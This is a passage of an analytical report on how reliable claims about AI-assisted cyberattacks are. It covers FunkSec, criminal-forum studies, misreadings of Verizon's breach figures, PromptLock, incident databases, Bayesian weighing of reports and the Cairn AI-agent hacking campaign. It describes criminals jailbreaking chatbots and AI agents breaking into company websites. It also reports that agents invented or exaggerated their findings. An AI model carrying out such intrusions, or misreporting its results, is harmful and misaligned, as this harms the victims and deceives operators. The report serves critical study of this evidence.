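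The same analysts gave good reasons to doubt that. Check Point Research judged that the numbers might hide "a more modest reality" and that inexperienced people who wanted recognition probably did most of the core work. Some of the leaked data came from earlier campaigns by hacktivists, people who break into systems for political reasons. The Record's *New amateurish ransomware group FunkSec using AI to develop malware* reports that FunkSec sometimes demanded unusually low ransoms, as little as $10,000. One of FunkSec's first publications was a supposed recording of a call between Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu, which Check Point found was clearly AI-generated.

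FunkSec very likely used AI in its attacks, but the figure of 85 is a count of announcements. If a group republishes data that someone else stole years ago, its use of AI contributed nothing to the theft. AI may have helped FunkSec look like a major gang more than it helped the group carry out attacks.

Check Point also warned that assessments of ransomware groups often rely on the groups' own claims, and others then relied on FunkSec's. The AI Incident Database's *FunkSec* (2025) used them to describe an AI-assisted campaign that "allegedly" had over 80 targets. The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper on ransomware included no such qualifier and stated that FunkSec carried out 34 attacks in 2023, the year before the group first appeared.

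### The gang that was too busy

On 1 December 2026, a ransom gang's reply to one victim made international news. TechRadar's *We are too busy currently* said in its headline that hackers were launching so many AI-based attacks that they had no time to collect the ransoms.

Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article, includes an account from Guy Segal, the chief executive of Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps organisations after a break-in. On 29 October an American firm told Sygnia that a gang was demanding a ransom, but Sygnia had nobody free and turned the firm away. According to Segal, the firm then tried to pay the ransom, and the gang replied that it was too busy and would come back when it had capacity.

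The message therefore passed from the gang to the victim, then to Segal (directly or otherwise), and then to a reporter. The article names neither the gang nor the victim, so nobody else can check the story. Segal offered it as an example of how even cybercriminals seem to be struggling with the volume of hacks. The message as quoted doesn't mention AI, but TechRadar blamed the backlog on AI-based attacks in its headline.

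The gang probably was short of people, as it had little to gain by inventing an excuse not to take money. It might have wanted to keep the victim anxious while it searched the stolen files for something worth a higher price, but a victim who waits may also change its mind or call the police. However, three criminals with five victims could be short of people with or without AI. If AI agents had produced so many victims, it is also a little odd that the gang hadn't used a chatbot to negotiate.

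The rest of the article contains much better evidence that attacks rose in October. Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance companies, and most reported large increases, many between 30% and 100%. Sygnia's count had tripled from a year earlier, Kroll's was up 72%, LevelBlue's 60% and Booz Allen Hamilton's 27%. Sophos and Huntress had about as many incidents as in the previous October, though Sophos billed 23% more hours. At Rapid7, incidents rose 41%, but the number of severe ones stayed level. Its vice president Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders.

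These companies counted different things, so a shortage of investigators affects their counts differently. When Sygnia turns a victim away, the victim calls another company. If each victim has to call three companies before one accepts the case, requests for help triple even though the number of attacks hasn't changed. Counts of cases that companies worked on can instead understate an increase in attacks, because they can't rise much once every company is fully booked.

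Rejections are the most misleading measure. Segal said that Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Suppose a company can handle 50 cases a month. If 52 victims call, it rejects two, and if 60 call, it rejects ten. A 15% rise in demand therefore multiplies rejections by five.

Incidents probably did surge at many of these companies, and attackers' use of agents is a plausible cause, given what investigators had already found on attackers' machines. But the survey figures include all incidents, whether or not attackers used AI, and the gang's reply adds almost no further evidence.

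### Talk among peers

Criminals with nothing to sell may still lie to each other about using AI, because forum members want to look skilled. Some now post long chatbot-written explanations to build a reputation. But criminals often have more reason to stay silent. A profitable trick stops being profitable when thousands of people copy it, and the police can read public forums too. On criminal forums devoted to programming, many members also look down on AI, and some claim to recognise AI-written code by its style, so a member who relied on it might prefer not to mention it.

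Hughes and colleagues carried out the largest study of this kind of talk. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, for words such as "Claude", "LLM", "prompt" and "model". They kept only threads started after the beginning of November 2022, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. Two researchers then read and coded a sample of 3,203.

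The larger number counts threads in which at least one post contained a word like "model" or "prompt". Such words turn up in all sorts of conversations, so it is not a count of criminals using AI. The team sorted the threads by subject with a statistical model and identified 11 AI-related topics, with never more than 100 threads in a month.

Their main finding is that AI had done little to help beginners. Members who could already program found chatbots useful for things they used to look up, such as error messages and bits of standard code. Beginners benefited much less because they didn't know what to ask for and couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. When one member posted a method for disguising malicious software with the help of the Chinese model DeepSeek, a more experienced member joked that the result would be very easy to catch. The researchers found no credible account of a model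 discovering a new software flaw. The people who were happiest with AI coding were often describing how they used it in their day jobs or hobbies.

Even without a chatbot, a beginner can find plenty of cheap or free ready-made scripts on criminal forums. If AI helps a novice write a mediocre tool when a better one is available for free, that may be impressive for a novice, but the AI has provided almost no uplift.

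AI mattered more in businesses that needed large amounts of text and pictures. Members used it to fill websites that earn money from advertising, to write e-books and to run romance scams. One said that answering with a cloned voice in real time made people trust him more. Even so, many complained of tedious manual work and falling income, partly because everyone else was doing the same thing.

Guardrails seem to have helped, a conclusion Hughes and colleagues admit is surprising for a paper so critical of the AI industry. From late 2024, members increasingly complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and stopped working within days or a week. Older open models can be jailbroken permanently, but members found them slower and less capable.

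Hughes and colleagues argue from what forum members didn't say. If AI had given criminals important new abilities, they reason, somebody would have boasted about it, and sellers would have packaged the method into guides and services, as happened with many earlier techniques. The best reply I have found is from a forum member in 2023, who observed that the few who succeed avoid attention, while some of those who fail become gurus.

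 The argument works well for methods that someone can package and sell, and less well for those that earn more when kept secret.

### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which brought the pool to 175,290 threads. About 77,000 of those were added in seven months, roughly four times the earlier monthly rate. Some of the growth may come from changes in what the Cambridge centre collected, but it fits what the researchers read in the threads. From January, many forum members began using Claude for "vibe coding", describing a program in ordinary language and letting the model write it.

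Adoption had changed much more than the benefits had. Members mostly used Claude for the ordinary programming that any online business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and more people complained about AI-written projects they could no longer maintain. A typical member announced a finished program and then discovered that nobody would pay for it. Some members discussed AI agents, mainly for dull administrative jobs and running fake accounts.

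The evidence for 2026 is thinner. The researchers read 575 threads from the extended sample. A language model had picked 548 of them, so at most 27 came only from the other two sampling methods. The data also stop several months before Check Point and the FBI described criminals' use of the ARTEX agents, so they can't show whether beginners did any better with those agents.

### Threads chosen by a language model

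The researchers had good reason to be careful with threads that a model picked, because they had tested this kind of selection in the first part of the study. They drew 300 threads at random, balanced across forums and dates, and another 300 balanced across topics. They also used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to search all 97,895 threads for those about vibe coding or hacking with AI, and they read all 2,603 that it flagged.

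About 80% of the flagged threads were relevant, but the model almost always assigned the wrong detailed label. It marked 106 threads as cases where AI helped someone overcome a barrier and 244 as cases where AI changed how someone worked. An analyst who trusted those labels could have reported 350 examples of AI transforming cybercrime.

Even with correct labels, the model would have missed many relevant threads. The flagged threads were longer, more detailed and mostly about vibe coding, because the prompt asked for threads like that. The random threads contained other uses of AI that were far more common but didn't appear among the flagged ones. A better model would have identified the vibe-coding threads more accurately but still missed these other uses. The 80% is the share of flagged threads that were relevant, so it doesn't measure how many relevant threads the model left out.

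### Eight mentions on Dread

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) counted words instead of reading threads. The researchers collected 373,024 posts and comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large English-language dark-web forum. They arranged the communities in six stages, from acquiring technical skills to laundering the money, and searched for 32 expressions such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT".

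About 0.3% of the posts and comments, 1,102 in all, mentioned AI. The hacking community accounted for 682 of these. The last two stages, where people discuss defrauding banks and laundering the proceeds, had three and five respectively.

Those two communities are small, so they would have few mentions anyway, but eight is still clearly low. They would have had about 52 at the average rate for the whole collection, and about 24 at the average rate outside the hacking community. However, mentioning AI isn't the same as using it, and the search terms don't include the plain word "AI", so the search would miss a launderer who wrote "I got AI to do the paperwork".

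The two studies seem to disagree about where AI matters. On Dread, most of the talk was about hacking, while Hughes and colleagues found most of the practical use in scams and spam. This is partly because the studies covered different forums, and partly because people who talk about hacking with AI are often speculating, which is clear from reading their posts but not from counting words.

Sundriyal and colleagues say the launderers' silence about AI could reflect a real limit on its usefulness, a delay before they adopt it, or how they talk on a forum that outsiders can read. They don't claim that launderers avoid AI.

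### Who doesn't post

Even a careful reader of a sample can also miss rare uses. If none of 300 randomly chosen threads describes a particular use of AI, then at the 95% confidence level that use could still appear in up to 1% of all threads. In a pool of 97,895 threads, that is nearly 1,000.

The bigger gap is in who uses the forums in the Cambridge study. Anyone can join, so they attract hobbyists, beginners and small-time fraudsters. Closed ransomware groups make their plans elsewhere, and state hackers have no reason to ask strangers for advice. The group behind the GTG-1002 campaign could have spent months building its system without leaving one post for a researcher to find. The finding that AI has done little for beginners on public forums may be correct, but it is very weak evidence about groups like that.

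Leaked private chats partly fill this gap, because the people in them weren't writing for customers, victims or the public. Black Basta's members, for example, discussed ChatGPT among themselves. But researchers only get such chats when somebody leaks or seizes them, and the gangs this happens to may not be typical.

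## How news coverage and incident databases distort the count

Few people read criminal forums or security companies' reports. Most read a journalist's account, which often relies on a press release summarising a report. Each version is shorter than the last, and writers usually cut the qualifications first because the sentences still make sense without them.

### How AI got credit for 31% of breaches

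On 19 May 2026 Verizon reported that exploiting software vulnerabilities had become the most common way for attackers to get into an organisation. It was the first step in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Three days later, a government agency announced that AI had assisted attackers in 31% of breaches.

Verizon's full report doesn't attribute the 31% to AI. The figure covers about 20,000 breaches and excludes those that employees caused through mistakes or misuse of their access. The report then discusses patching, or installing fixes. In 2025 organisations fully patched only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% in 2024. The typical organisation had 16 of these to patch, up from 11 the year before, and the median time to finish patching one rose from 32 days to 43.

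Verizon discussed attackers' use of AI separately, using data on accounts that Anthropic had banned. Of the 837 cases in which those users sought help with a technique for getting into a network, 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. This is a share of requests for help and is unrelated to the 31% share of breaches, but the two numbers are close enough that a hurried reader could take one as confirmation of the other. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) also reports the 31% separately from its findings on attackers' use of AI.

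In its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon recast the 31% as the share of "all breaches" that start with exploitation "in an AI world". That phrase puts AI next to the number without making any definite claim about it. Verizon then adds that attackers use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities faster, which has cut the time for defence "from months to mere hours". This may well be true of some attacks, but the press release doesn't estimate how many.

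Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) went further on the same day, opening with the statement that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had surpassed stolen credentials. Verizon's press release had used that phrase only to remark that such vulnerabilities were in the news. Reuters applied it to all the vulnerabilities in the 31%, as if AI had found them all. Further down, the article did include Verizon's calmer conclusion about attackers' use of AI.

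Other outlets explicitly claimed that attackers had used AI, including Healthcare Innovation in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds*. The full headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* claimed that AI had helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches, but the article says only that exploitation caused 31% of breaches. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, repeated Hackread's claim in the headline of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), published on 22 May, and cited Hackread as its source.

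The headlines would need one more quantity to be correct:

share of breaches in which AI helped exploit a vulnerability = 31% × a

Here a is the share of those exploits in which attackers used AI. Hackread's headline is true only if a is 1. If a were 10%, AI-assisted exploits would account for about 3% of breaches. None of these publications gives an estimate of a. Exploitation already accounted for 20% of breaches in the previous edition, so even if AI had caused the whole increase, it would account for 11 of the 31 percentage points.

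The claim about speed is also a weaker explanation than it sounds. Of 991 vulnerabilities on the government's list that attackers had exploited in the past year, Verizon's analysts classed nearly half as "persistent". Attackers exploited these on 96% of days on average, and four-fifths of them dated from before 2024. AI might help an attacker use a new flaw within hours, but that makes little difference when the victim has had two years to install the fix. SecureWorld's *Verizon DBIR 2026* nevertheless shortened the reported time again, from hours to minutes.

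Verizon found that attackers used stolen credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method it compared. The drop to 13% applies only to the attacker's first step, a qualification Hackread left out when it announced "the death of the stolen password".

Some journalists avoided these mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reported the 31% and the rise from 20% without crediting AI. CPO Magazine pointed out that the data end in October 2025, so AI developments in 2026 could not have contributed, and suggested that organisations were struggling to keep up with patching. (Attackers did have AI models in 2025, of course, so the dates don't rule out some effect.)

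Even a company's own web page can misstate its findings. The median user in Anthropic's data sought help with 15 techniques, but the text of Verizon's web page for the report gives this as "15%", alongside figures that really are percentages.

### PromptLock and its correction

In late August 2025, ESET's researchers found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files so that antivirus products can check them. The program used a language model to write its malicious scripts as it ran. ESET called it the first known AI-powered ransomware, but added that it had seen no attacks using it and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. Many headlines repeated the claim that it was the first but left out these caveats.

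In early September, researchers at New York University said they had built the program to study whether a language model could carry out a ransomware attack by itself, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. ESET, which had suggested something like this from the start, then updated its announcement to say that PromptLock closely resembled the university's prototype.

Even after the correction, Verizon's May 2026 report described PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware, without mentioning the university. The description appears in the August entry of a month-by-month review of the previous year. Verizon took the review from its monthly intelligence briefings, so it most likely wrote the entry before the correction and never updated it. The same entry calls LAMEHUG, a program that Russian hackers used against Ukraine, an "experiment". A reader who knew only this entry would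 think PromptLock was the more serious of the two, although attackers used only LAMEHUG.

One example can't show what proportion of the coverage went uncorrected. But this one comes from specialists who had eight months to notice the error, and many other people cite their report. News of the first AI-powered ransomware also makes a better story than a correction saying it was a university experiment.

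### What counts as an incident

Incident databases have written rules for what to include, which should make them more reliable than headlines, but those rules differ a great deal from one database to another.

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Anyone can submit an article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Since an alleged harm is enough, an entry doesn't mean the editors have confirmed what happened.

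The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of submissions. It collects articles from a news-monitoring service, uses machine-learning models to pick out those about harm from AI, and groups articles that seem to describe the same event. It defines an "incident" as an event in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and a "hazard" as one in which it plausibly could have, so PromptLock would be a hazard. Software can process far more articles than human editors can, but an article may not be about one specific event. For example, the monitor counted a CrowdStrike report on many intrusions as one incident.

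Verizon maintains a third kind of database, which covers security incidents whether or not they involve AI. Almost a hundred organisations contribute, including investigators, insurers and police forces. An incident qualifies if:

- somebody has confirmed that it harmed the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information;
- at least one type of action, such as hacking or malware, is known;
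- the record contains at least seven details about the attack, with exceptions for confirmed breaches and for attacks that flood a system with traffic;
- it took place in the right 12 months and affected an organisation.

The last condition excludes most fraud against individuals, which accounts for many of the complaints the FBI receives. A romance scam with a cloned voice could be included in either of the AI databases, but Verizon's would include it only if it also harmed an organisation.

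### One campaign, 34 reports

The AI Incident Database lists the GTG-1002 espionage campaign as Incident 1263 and attaches 34 reports to it. These include AI News' *Anthropic details cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI* (2025) and an Ars Technica article that quoted researchers who doubted Anthropic's account. Anyone who counted each report as a separate attack would therefore count this campaign 34 times, and the Ars Technica article would add to the total despite the doubts it reported.

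The count for this campaign also depends heavily on the unit. It can be counted as one campaign, about 30 targets, a handful of confirmed intrusions or 34 reports. All of these numbers are correct, but only the number of intrusions measures successful attacks, and Anthropic never gave an exact figure for it.

This incident received unusual attention. Its reports are numbered around 6,640, so if the database numbers both reports and incidents in sequence, the database held about five reports per incident at the time. Suppose ten incidents occur in one year and each gets three articles, for a total of 30. The next year there are again ten, but one gets 34 articles while the others still get three each. The total rises to 61, so a chart of articles would make it look as if AI incidents had doubled.

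Merging articles removes this error. Software can easily recognise copies such as CGTN's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, report says* (2026), which credits Reuters and repeats most of the Reuters story about the Verizon report word for word. It is harder to recognise that two differently worded articles depend on the same source, or that two similarly worded articles describe different attacks.

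Even perfect merging would produce a count of entries, not attacks. The AI Incident Database lists GTG-1002 as one incident and FunkSec's campaign, with its 80 or more alleged victims, also as one. A fraud against one person would be one incident too.

Combining databases reintroduces duplicates. GTG-1002 also has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, so anyone who adds up the entries without checking for overlap would count the campaign twice. The entry's opening description also omits a qualification. It lists operations from scouting to data theft "at approximately 30 entities", and a reader could easily infer that the hackers stole data from all of them.

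Some of the campaign's victims may also be in Verizon's data, but nobody can check. Contributors leave out anything that would identify a victim, and Verizon says it couldn't match a publicly known breach to its own records. Leaving out these details protects victims and encourages companies to share cases, but it also prevents outsiders from removing the overlap between Verizon's breaches and other lists.

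Verizon's analysts describe ransomware groups that also distort the count by reposting old breaches, copying victims from their partners' lists and inventing others. To gauge the scale, the analysts compared the number of victims each group named with the number of payments to its known cryptocurrency wallets. For the median group, the number of payments was about 9% of the number of named victims. In cases where Verizon knew the outcome directly, 31% of victims had paid. The analysts took the lower figure as a sign that many of the named victims could be fabricated.

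They also noted that victims who pay quickly may never be named, and this could explain more of the gap than one might expect. Suppose a group attacks 100 real organisations and 31 of them pay, 24 of them fast enough to stay off the list. The list then has 76 names, all of them real victims, but only 7 of them (9%) paid. Groups do invent victims, but this comparison can't show how many.

### What the databases can support

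The people who maintain these databases are mostly frank about their limits. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025), Kevin Paeth and colleagues, several of whom have worked on the database, reviewed more than 750 of its incidents and two systems for classifying them. They found that better editing can't fully resolve the ambiguity in some kinds of incident, and that uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor likely includes only a subset of incidents, since it draws on the news.

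Neither database can show what share of attacks use AI, because neither is meant to include attacks that don't. Verizon's data do include such attacks, but they are still a sample of what its contributors happened to see. Verizon gives a margin of error of at most 0.9 percentage points for its breaches, but this covers only chance and not the biases in how the data were collected. Verizon acknowledges that public breaches are more likely to enter the data and that ransomware may be over-represented because examples are so easy to collect. In an appendix to the report, Tony Martin-Vegue, a cyber-risk specialist, warns that finding ransomware in 48% of breaches doesn't mean an organisation has a 48% chance of being hit by it.

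Trends are not much more reliable, because the way incidents are collected and sorted can change. The 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches, Verizon's most ever, but Verizon had also added contributors and begun collecting more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns. The share of breaches that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, but that year Verizon began to track pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win a victim's cooperation, as a separate way in. Without the new category, the share would have been 16%, so the change in sorting accounts for a third of the apparent drop.

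A count of AI incidents has these problems and also depends on what journalists choose to cover. If editors lost interest in AI-written phishing emails, the count could fall even as the number of emails rose.

The databases are much better for finding examples than for counting incidents. One well-documented entry can disprove a claim that something never happens, and a collection of entries can show what kinds of harm people have reported, which is useful for deciding what to investigate. The AI Incident Database also keeps competing accounts together. Its entry for Incident 1263, for example, includes both the articles that repeat Anthropic's claims and the researchers' doubts.

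## How to weigh a single incident report

Almost everyone who publishes a report of an AI-assisted attack has some interest in it, so a reader who dismissed every interested party would have very little left to read. It is more useful to ask how far a report should change one's mind, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a reader gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

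Suppose the claim is that attackers used AI in a particular break-in, and that attackers use AI in 20% of similar break-ins. The prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A security company then publishes a report that it would be three times as likely to publish if the claim were true as if it were false. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 43%. The report has more than doubled the probability, but the claim is still more likely false than true.

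A reader who thinks AI plays a part in only 5% of such break-ins would reach 14% from the same report. Both readers give the report the same weight, but they start from different estimates of how common AI use is, and no single report can settle which estimate is right.

People tend not to consider how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. The login from Russia at the Illinois water district fitted a contractor's holiday there as well as it fitted a hacking attack. A group's label in the withdrawn 80% ransomware paper barely changes the likelihood ratio for any one attack, because the group would have the label whether or not it used AI that time.

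Investigators' error rate also limits the ratio. If they would wrongly report AI in 1% of attacks that didn't involve it, the ratio for their report can't exceed 100, however precise the technical details look.

Each ratio applies to only one claim. For example, an AI agent's complete log might have a ratio of 50 for the claim that attackers used AI, but about 1 for the claim that they would have failed without it.

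### Five articles and one investigation

To combine several pieces of evidence, one multiplies their ratios. Five reports with a ratio of 3 each give 3⁵ = 243, which turns prior odds of 0.25 into about 61, or a probability of 98%. But this works only if the reports are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make the same error in the others more likely. If four of the five reports just repeat the first, they would have appeared whether the first was right or wrong, so each of the four has a ratio of 1. The probability then stays at 43%, the result of the first report alone.

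Most big stories are repeated by outlets that did not investigate them. On 19 October 2026, Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) described a Chinese-speaking hacker whose AI agents had broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Claims Journal, an insurance news site, reprinted the article as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). Other versions ran as Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026), IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) and EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026). Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026), in *Fortune*, repeated the figures and credited Reuters. Anyone who searched for the story that week would have found half a dozen articles based on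 a single investigation.

Details also change between versions of a report. The headline of Arghire (2026), *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, gives the right number, but the page's search-engine summary says the operations "hit hundreds of organizations". That may be true if "hit" includes attempts, but few readers would take it that way.

A later article deserves weight for anything its writer found out independently. Suppose a journalist reaches a victim who confirms the attack, and such a confirmation is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 0.25 × 3 × 5 = 3.75, or a probability of 79%. The confirmation raises the probability more than any number of reprints would.

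### Which evidence counts most

For the claim that attackers used AI in a real attack, a reasonable order is:

1. Logs or tools recovered from the attacker. An ordinary break-in would not leave behind instructions to an AI agent and a record of the agent's decisions, so the ratio can be very high. A tool without a victim is worth much less, as PromptLock showed.
2. Confirmation by the victim. Companies rarely gain by admitting a break-in that didn't happen. However, most victims can confirm only the break-in and have no idea whether AI was involved.
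3. Indicators of compromise that others can check. These help to confirm the attack, but seldom AI's part in it.
4. Independent investigators. A second team counts fully if it has its own evidence, and hardly at all if it has only read the first team's report.
5. A stated denominator. Knowing how many targets the attackers tried does little to prove that they used AI. It matters a great deal for any claim about how well the AI worked.
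6. Admissions against interest. A company that publishes the weak points of its own story is probably more careful with the rest of it.

The order depends on the claim. For a claim about AI's success rate, the denominator would come near the top.

### Code and prose that look AI-written

Many claims of AI use begin with an analyst who thinks a phishing email or malicious code looks machine-made. Suppose 95% of AI-written phishing emails and 60% of human-written ones are fluent. AI-written emails are then about 1.6 times as likely to be fluent, so if the probability that AI wrote an email was 20%, finding that the email is fluent raises it to 28%.

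More signs, such as a polite tone and a tidy layout, add little to the first, because careful human writers tend to produce all three together. Multiplying three ratios of 1.6 would give about 4, which overstates the evidence. Code has a further problem, because a programmer may have copied an AI-written passage from a public website without using a model.

Sophos describes a somewhat better case. During negotiations with a victim, criminals using the DragonForce ransomware produced a detailed analysis of the stolen data, covering the personal information in it and the legal risks to the company. Sophos strongly suspects that AI wrote it. A person would need a lot of time and some legal knowledge to write it, so the ratio is higher than for a fluent email. A patient criminal could still have written it without AI, so Sophos's level of confidence seems about right.

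The absence of such signs is even weaker evidence and barely changes the probability that the attackers used AI. In the worked example at the start, investigators recognised AI in 5% of the AI-assisted attacks that defenders detected and wrongly saw it in 1% of the others. At those rates, a report of AI has a ratio of 5 and raises the probability from 20% to 56%. A report that mentions no AI has a ratio of 95% ÷ 99%, or 0.96, and lowers the probability from 20% to 19%.

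### The attacker who left the workshop behind

Sophos could prove AI use in the May 2026 intrusion it calls STAC6994 only because the attacker left the AI agents' development system on a device in the customer's network. The agents had built nearly 80 modules and tried more than 70 techniques for avoiding detection, and the system had saved the results of each round.

Sophos found no sign of AI in the malicious programs that the attacker deployed. An analyst who had only those programs would have had evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1, rather than in the hundreds.

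Sophos infers that AI-assisted attacks are more common than any security company can prove. That inference is sound as long as missed cases outnumber false ones, as in the worked example, where investigators miss 950 AI-assisted attacks and mislabel only 40 ordinary ones. Published figures can still be too high if investigators label whole groups as AI users.

We also can't use a lack of traces to estimate how often attackers use AI. If AI use leaves no trace, investigators would find none whether attackers used it in 10% of attacks or 90%. Someone who treats the lack of traces as a sign of skilful AI use has a theory that no investigation could contradict.

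Sophos also had an interest in doubting the agents' claim of near-universal success, because it makes one of the security products the agents were trying to get past. The doubt is still reasonable, since agents in other cases have also exaggerated.

### The autumn 2026 campaign

The campaign in the Reuters story has much better numbers than most. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026), the researcher's own account, explains how the security company NorForge found it. In September another company, Gambit Security, had recovered a criminal's server and found several AI systems on it, including Cairn. Cairn is a free program that gives AI agents a starting point and a goal and lets them work out the steps between. Its operators control it through a web page, and Fagerland wondered how many had forgotten to lock theirs. He soon found out by using ordinary search engines for internet-connected machines.

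More than 20 of the open control panels looked malicious, and 14 of them appeared to belong to one Chinese-speaking operator or group. Those 14 held over 1,100 attack projects. For each project, a panel showed the target, the goal, what the agents had discovered and what they planned to do next. This is the best kind of evidence that AI agents carried out attacks, because Fagerland could read the attacker's orders and watch the agents follow them. NorForge could have made errors when separating these panels from others that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers, but it rated its judgement of this group as high-confidence.

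According to Reuters, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites since 25 September and had got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. For most of those break-ins, the evidence is the agents' own records. Agents in the GTG-1002 campaign invented findings, so it matters how many of these break-ins someone else confirmed.

NorForge confirmed at least one break-in. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний*, a Russian summary of the findings, reports that the researchers found a working backdoor on the website of a large parts supplier. They also found hundreds of passwords, keys and other secrets in the panels' records, and an automatic check confirmed that 11% were valid. The other 89% could also have been real, since their owners may have changed them or the check may not have covered them.

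NorForge didn't name the victims or publish the panels' addresses, because anyone who opened the panels could have read the victims' secrets. Readers therefore can't check the findings themselves, but a Reuters reporter examined the hacker's Cairn activity, identified victims and contacted them. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, confirmed a break-in at a separate product-support site. Two smaller businesses also said the hacker had got in. Deere, which makes farm equipment, said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. The engine maker Cummins said it was still looking into a report about a supplier's website. The other victims did not reply.

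That makes three clear confirmations and one near-confirmation out of more than 100 companies. Nobody who answered denied the attack, but five answers are too few to establish the total. Even if a third of the agents' claims were false, the campaign would still have reached nearly 70 companies.

The cost figure is less certain. Fagerland, who had seen no bills, estimated that the agents had used about $5,000 worth of AI processing, or $50 for each successful break-in. The estimate also seems to cover only the models, not the servers or the operator's time. If the true cost were three times as high, each break-in would still have cost only $150.

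Even the identity of the models is inferred from the names the operator gave to the AI workers, as Fadda (2026) explains in *Dentro Cairn*, an Italian account of the findings. One name combined Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Code may have been running the DeepSeek model, so Anthropic's own models may have had no part in the work. Forlini nevertheless refers to "Anthropic's Claude Code models". Reuters also couldn't establish how much data the hacker took, if any.

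### What the attempts add

Suppose NorForge had reported only that AI agents got into SharkNinja's support site. Readers couldn't have told whether the agents succeeded on their first attempt or after a million failures. Because NorForge also reported the attempts, readers can estimate that about 8% of them succeeded and that each attempt cost about $4.

The 8% is rough. It divides companies by websites, and one company can own several. Some projects were probably still running when the count was published, so a few failures may have later become successes. The operator had also picked established online shops with a certain amount of traffic, so the rate doesn't apply to websites in general.

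Two other campaigns involving Cairn came with denominators too:

- Gambit counted 105 attack projects and at least 27 compromised companies between 10 and 15 September, which is about 26%. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, bases this on stolen data and tools from the attacker's server, on compromises that Gambit verified on live websites, and on the agents' own claims.
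- Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, with unauthorised access or stolen data at 10 of them, or about half. Mirko Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, notes that someone had supplied the agents with shared passwords for one target in advance.

The sixfold difference in rates doesn't show that one attacker's agents were six times better, because the targets were different, humans did different amounts of preparation, and each company defined success differently. Gambit's count, for example, includes companies compromised "to varying degrees".

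These investigations reinforce one another as evidence that attackers are using agents in real intrusions. Amazon separately found an unprotected Cairn panel, in which agents spent nearly a day failing to break into university servers before they discovered an unknown flaw in a medical imaging program. Zeljka Zorz (2026) reports in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document attacks with Cairn. Each company used its own evidence, so their likelihood ratios can be multiplied, at least roughly. Their reports don't confirm NorForge's figure of 100 companies, because they concern other attacks.

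The reports also share a bias. NorForge and Amazon could watch only operators who had left their panels open, and NorForge started looking because of Gambit's report. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity and supposed that state-sponsored attackers know how to secure a dashboard. Within five weeks, though, Unit 42 had linked its case to Chinese intelligence collection with moderate confidence. Careful attackers may be more successful than careless ones, or may use different tools.

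None of these investigations includes a comparison without AI. Measuring uplift in NorForge's case would require knowing how many of the 1,200 sites the same hacker could have entered in the same weeks with ordinary hacking tools, many of which are also automatic. If the answer is 60, the agents added about 40 companies, and if it is 5, about 95. The typical successful break-in took 23 hours, but that was agents' time and can't be converted into the hours a person would have needed. Unit 42 judged that AI had raised the volume and coverage of the attacks it studied but not their complexity. Fagerland, however, thought that some of the agents' solutions were beyond an unskilled hacker. These are expert opinions about different cases, and both could easily be right.

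### The attack on Hugging Face

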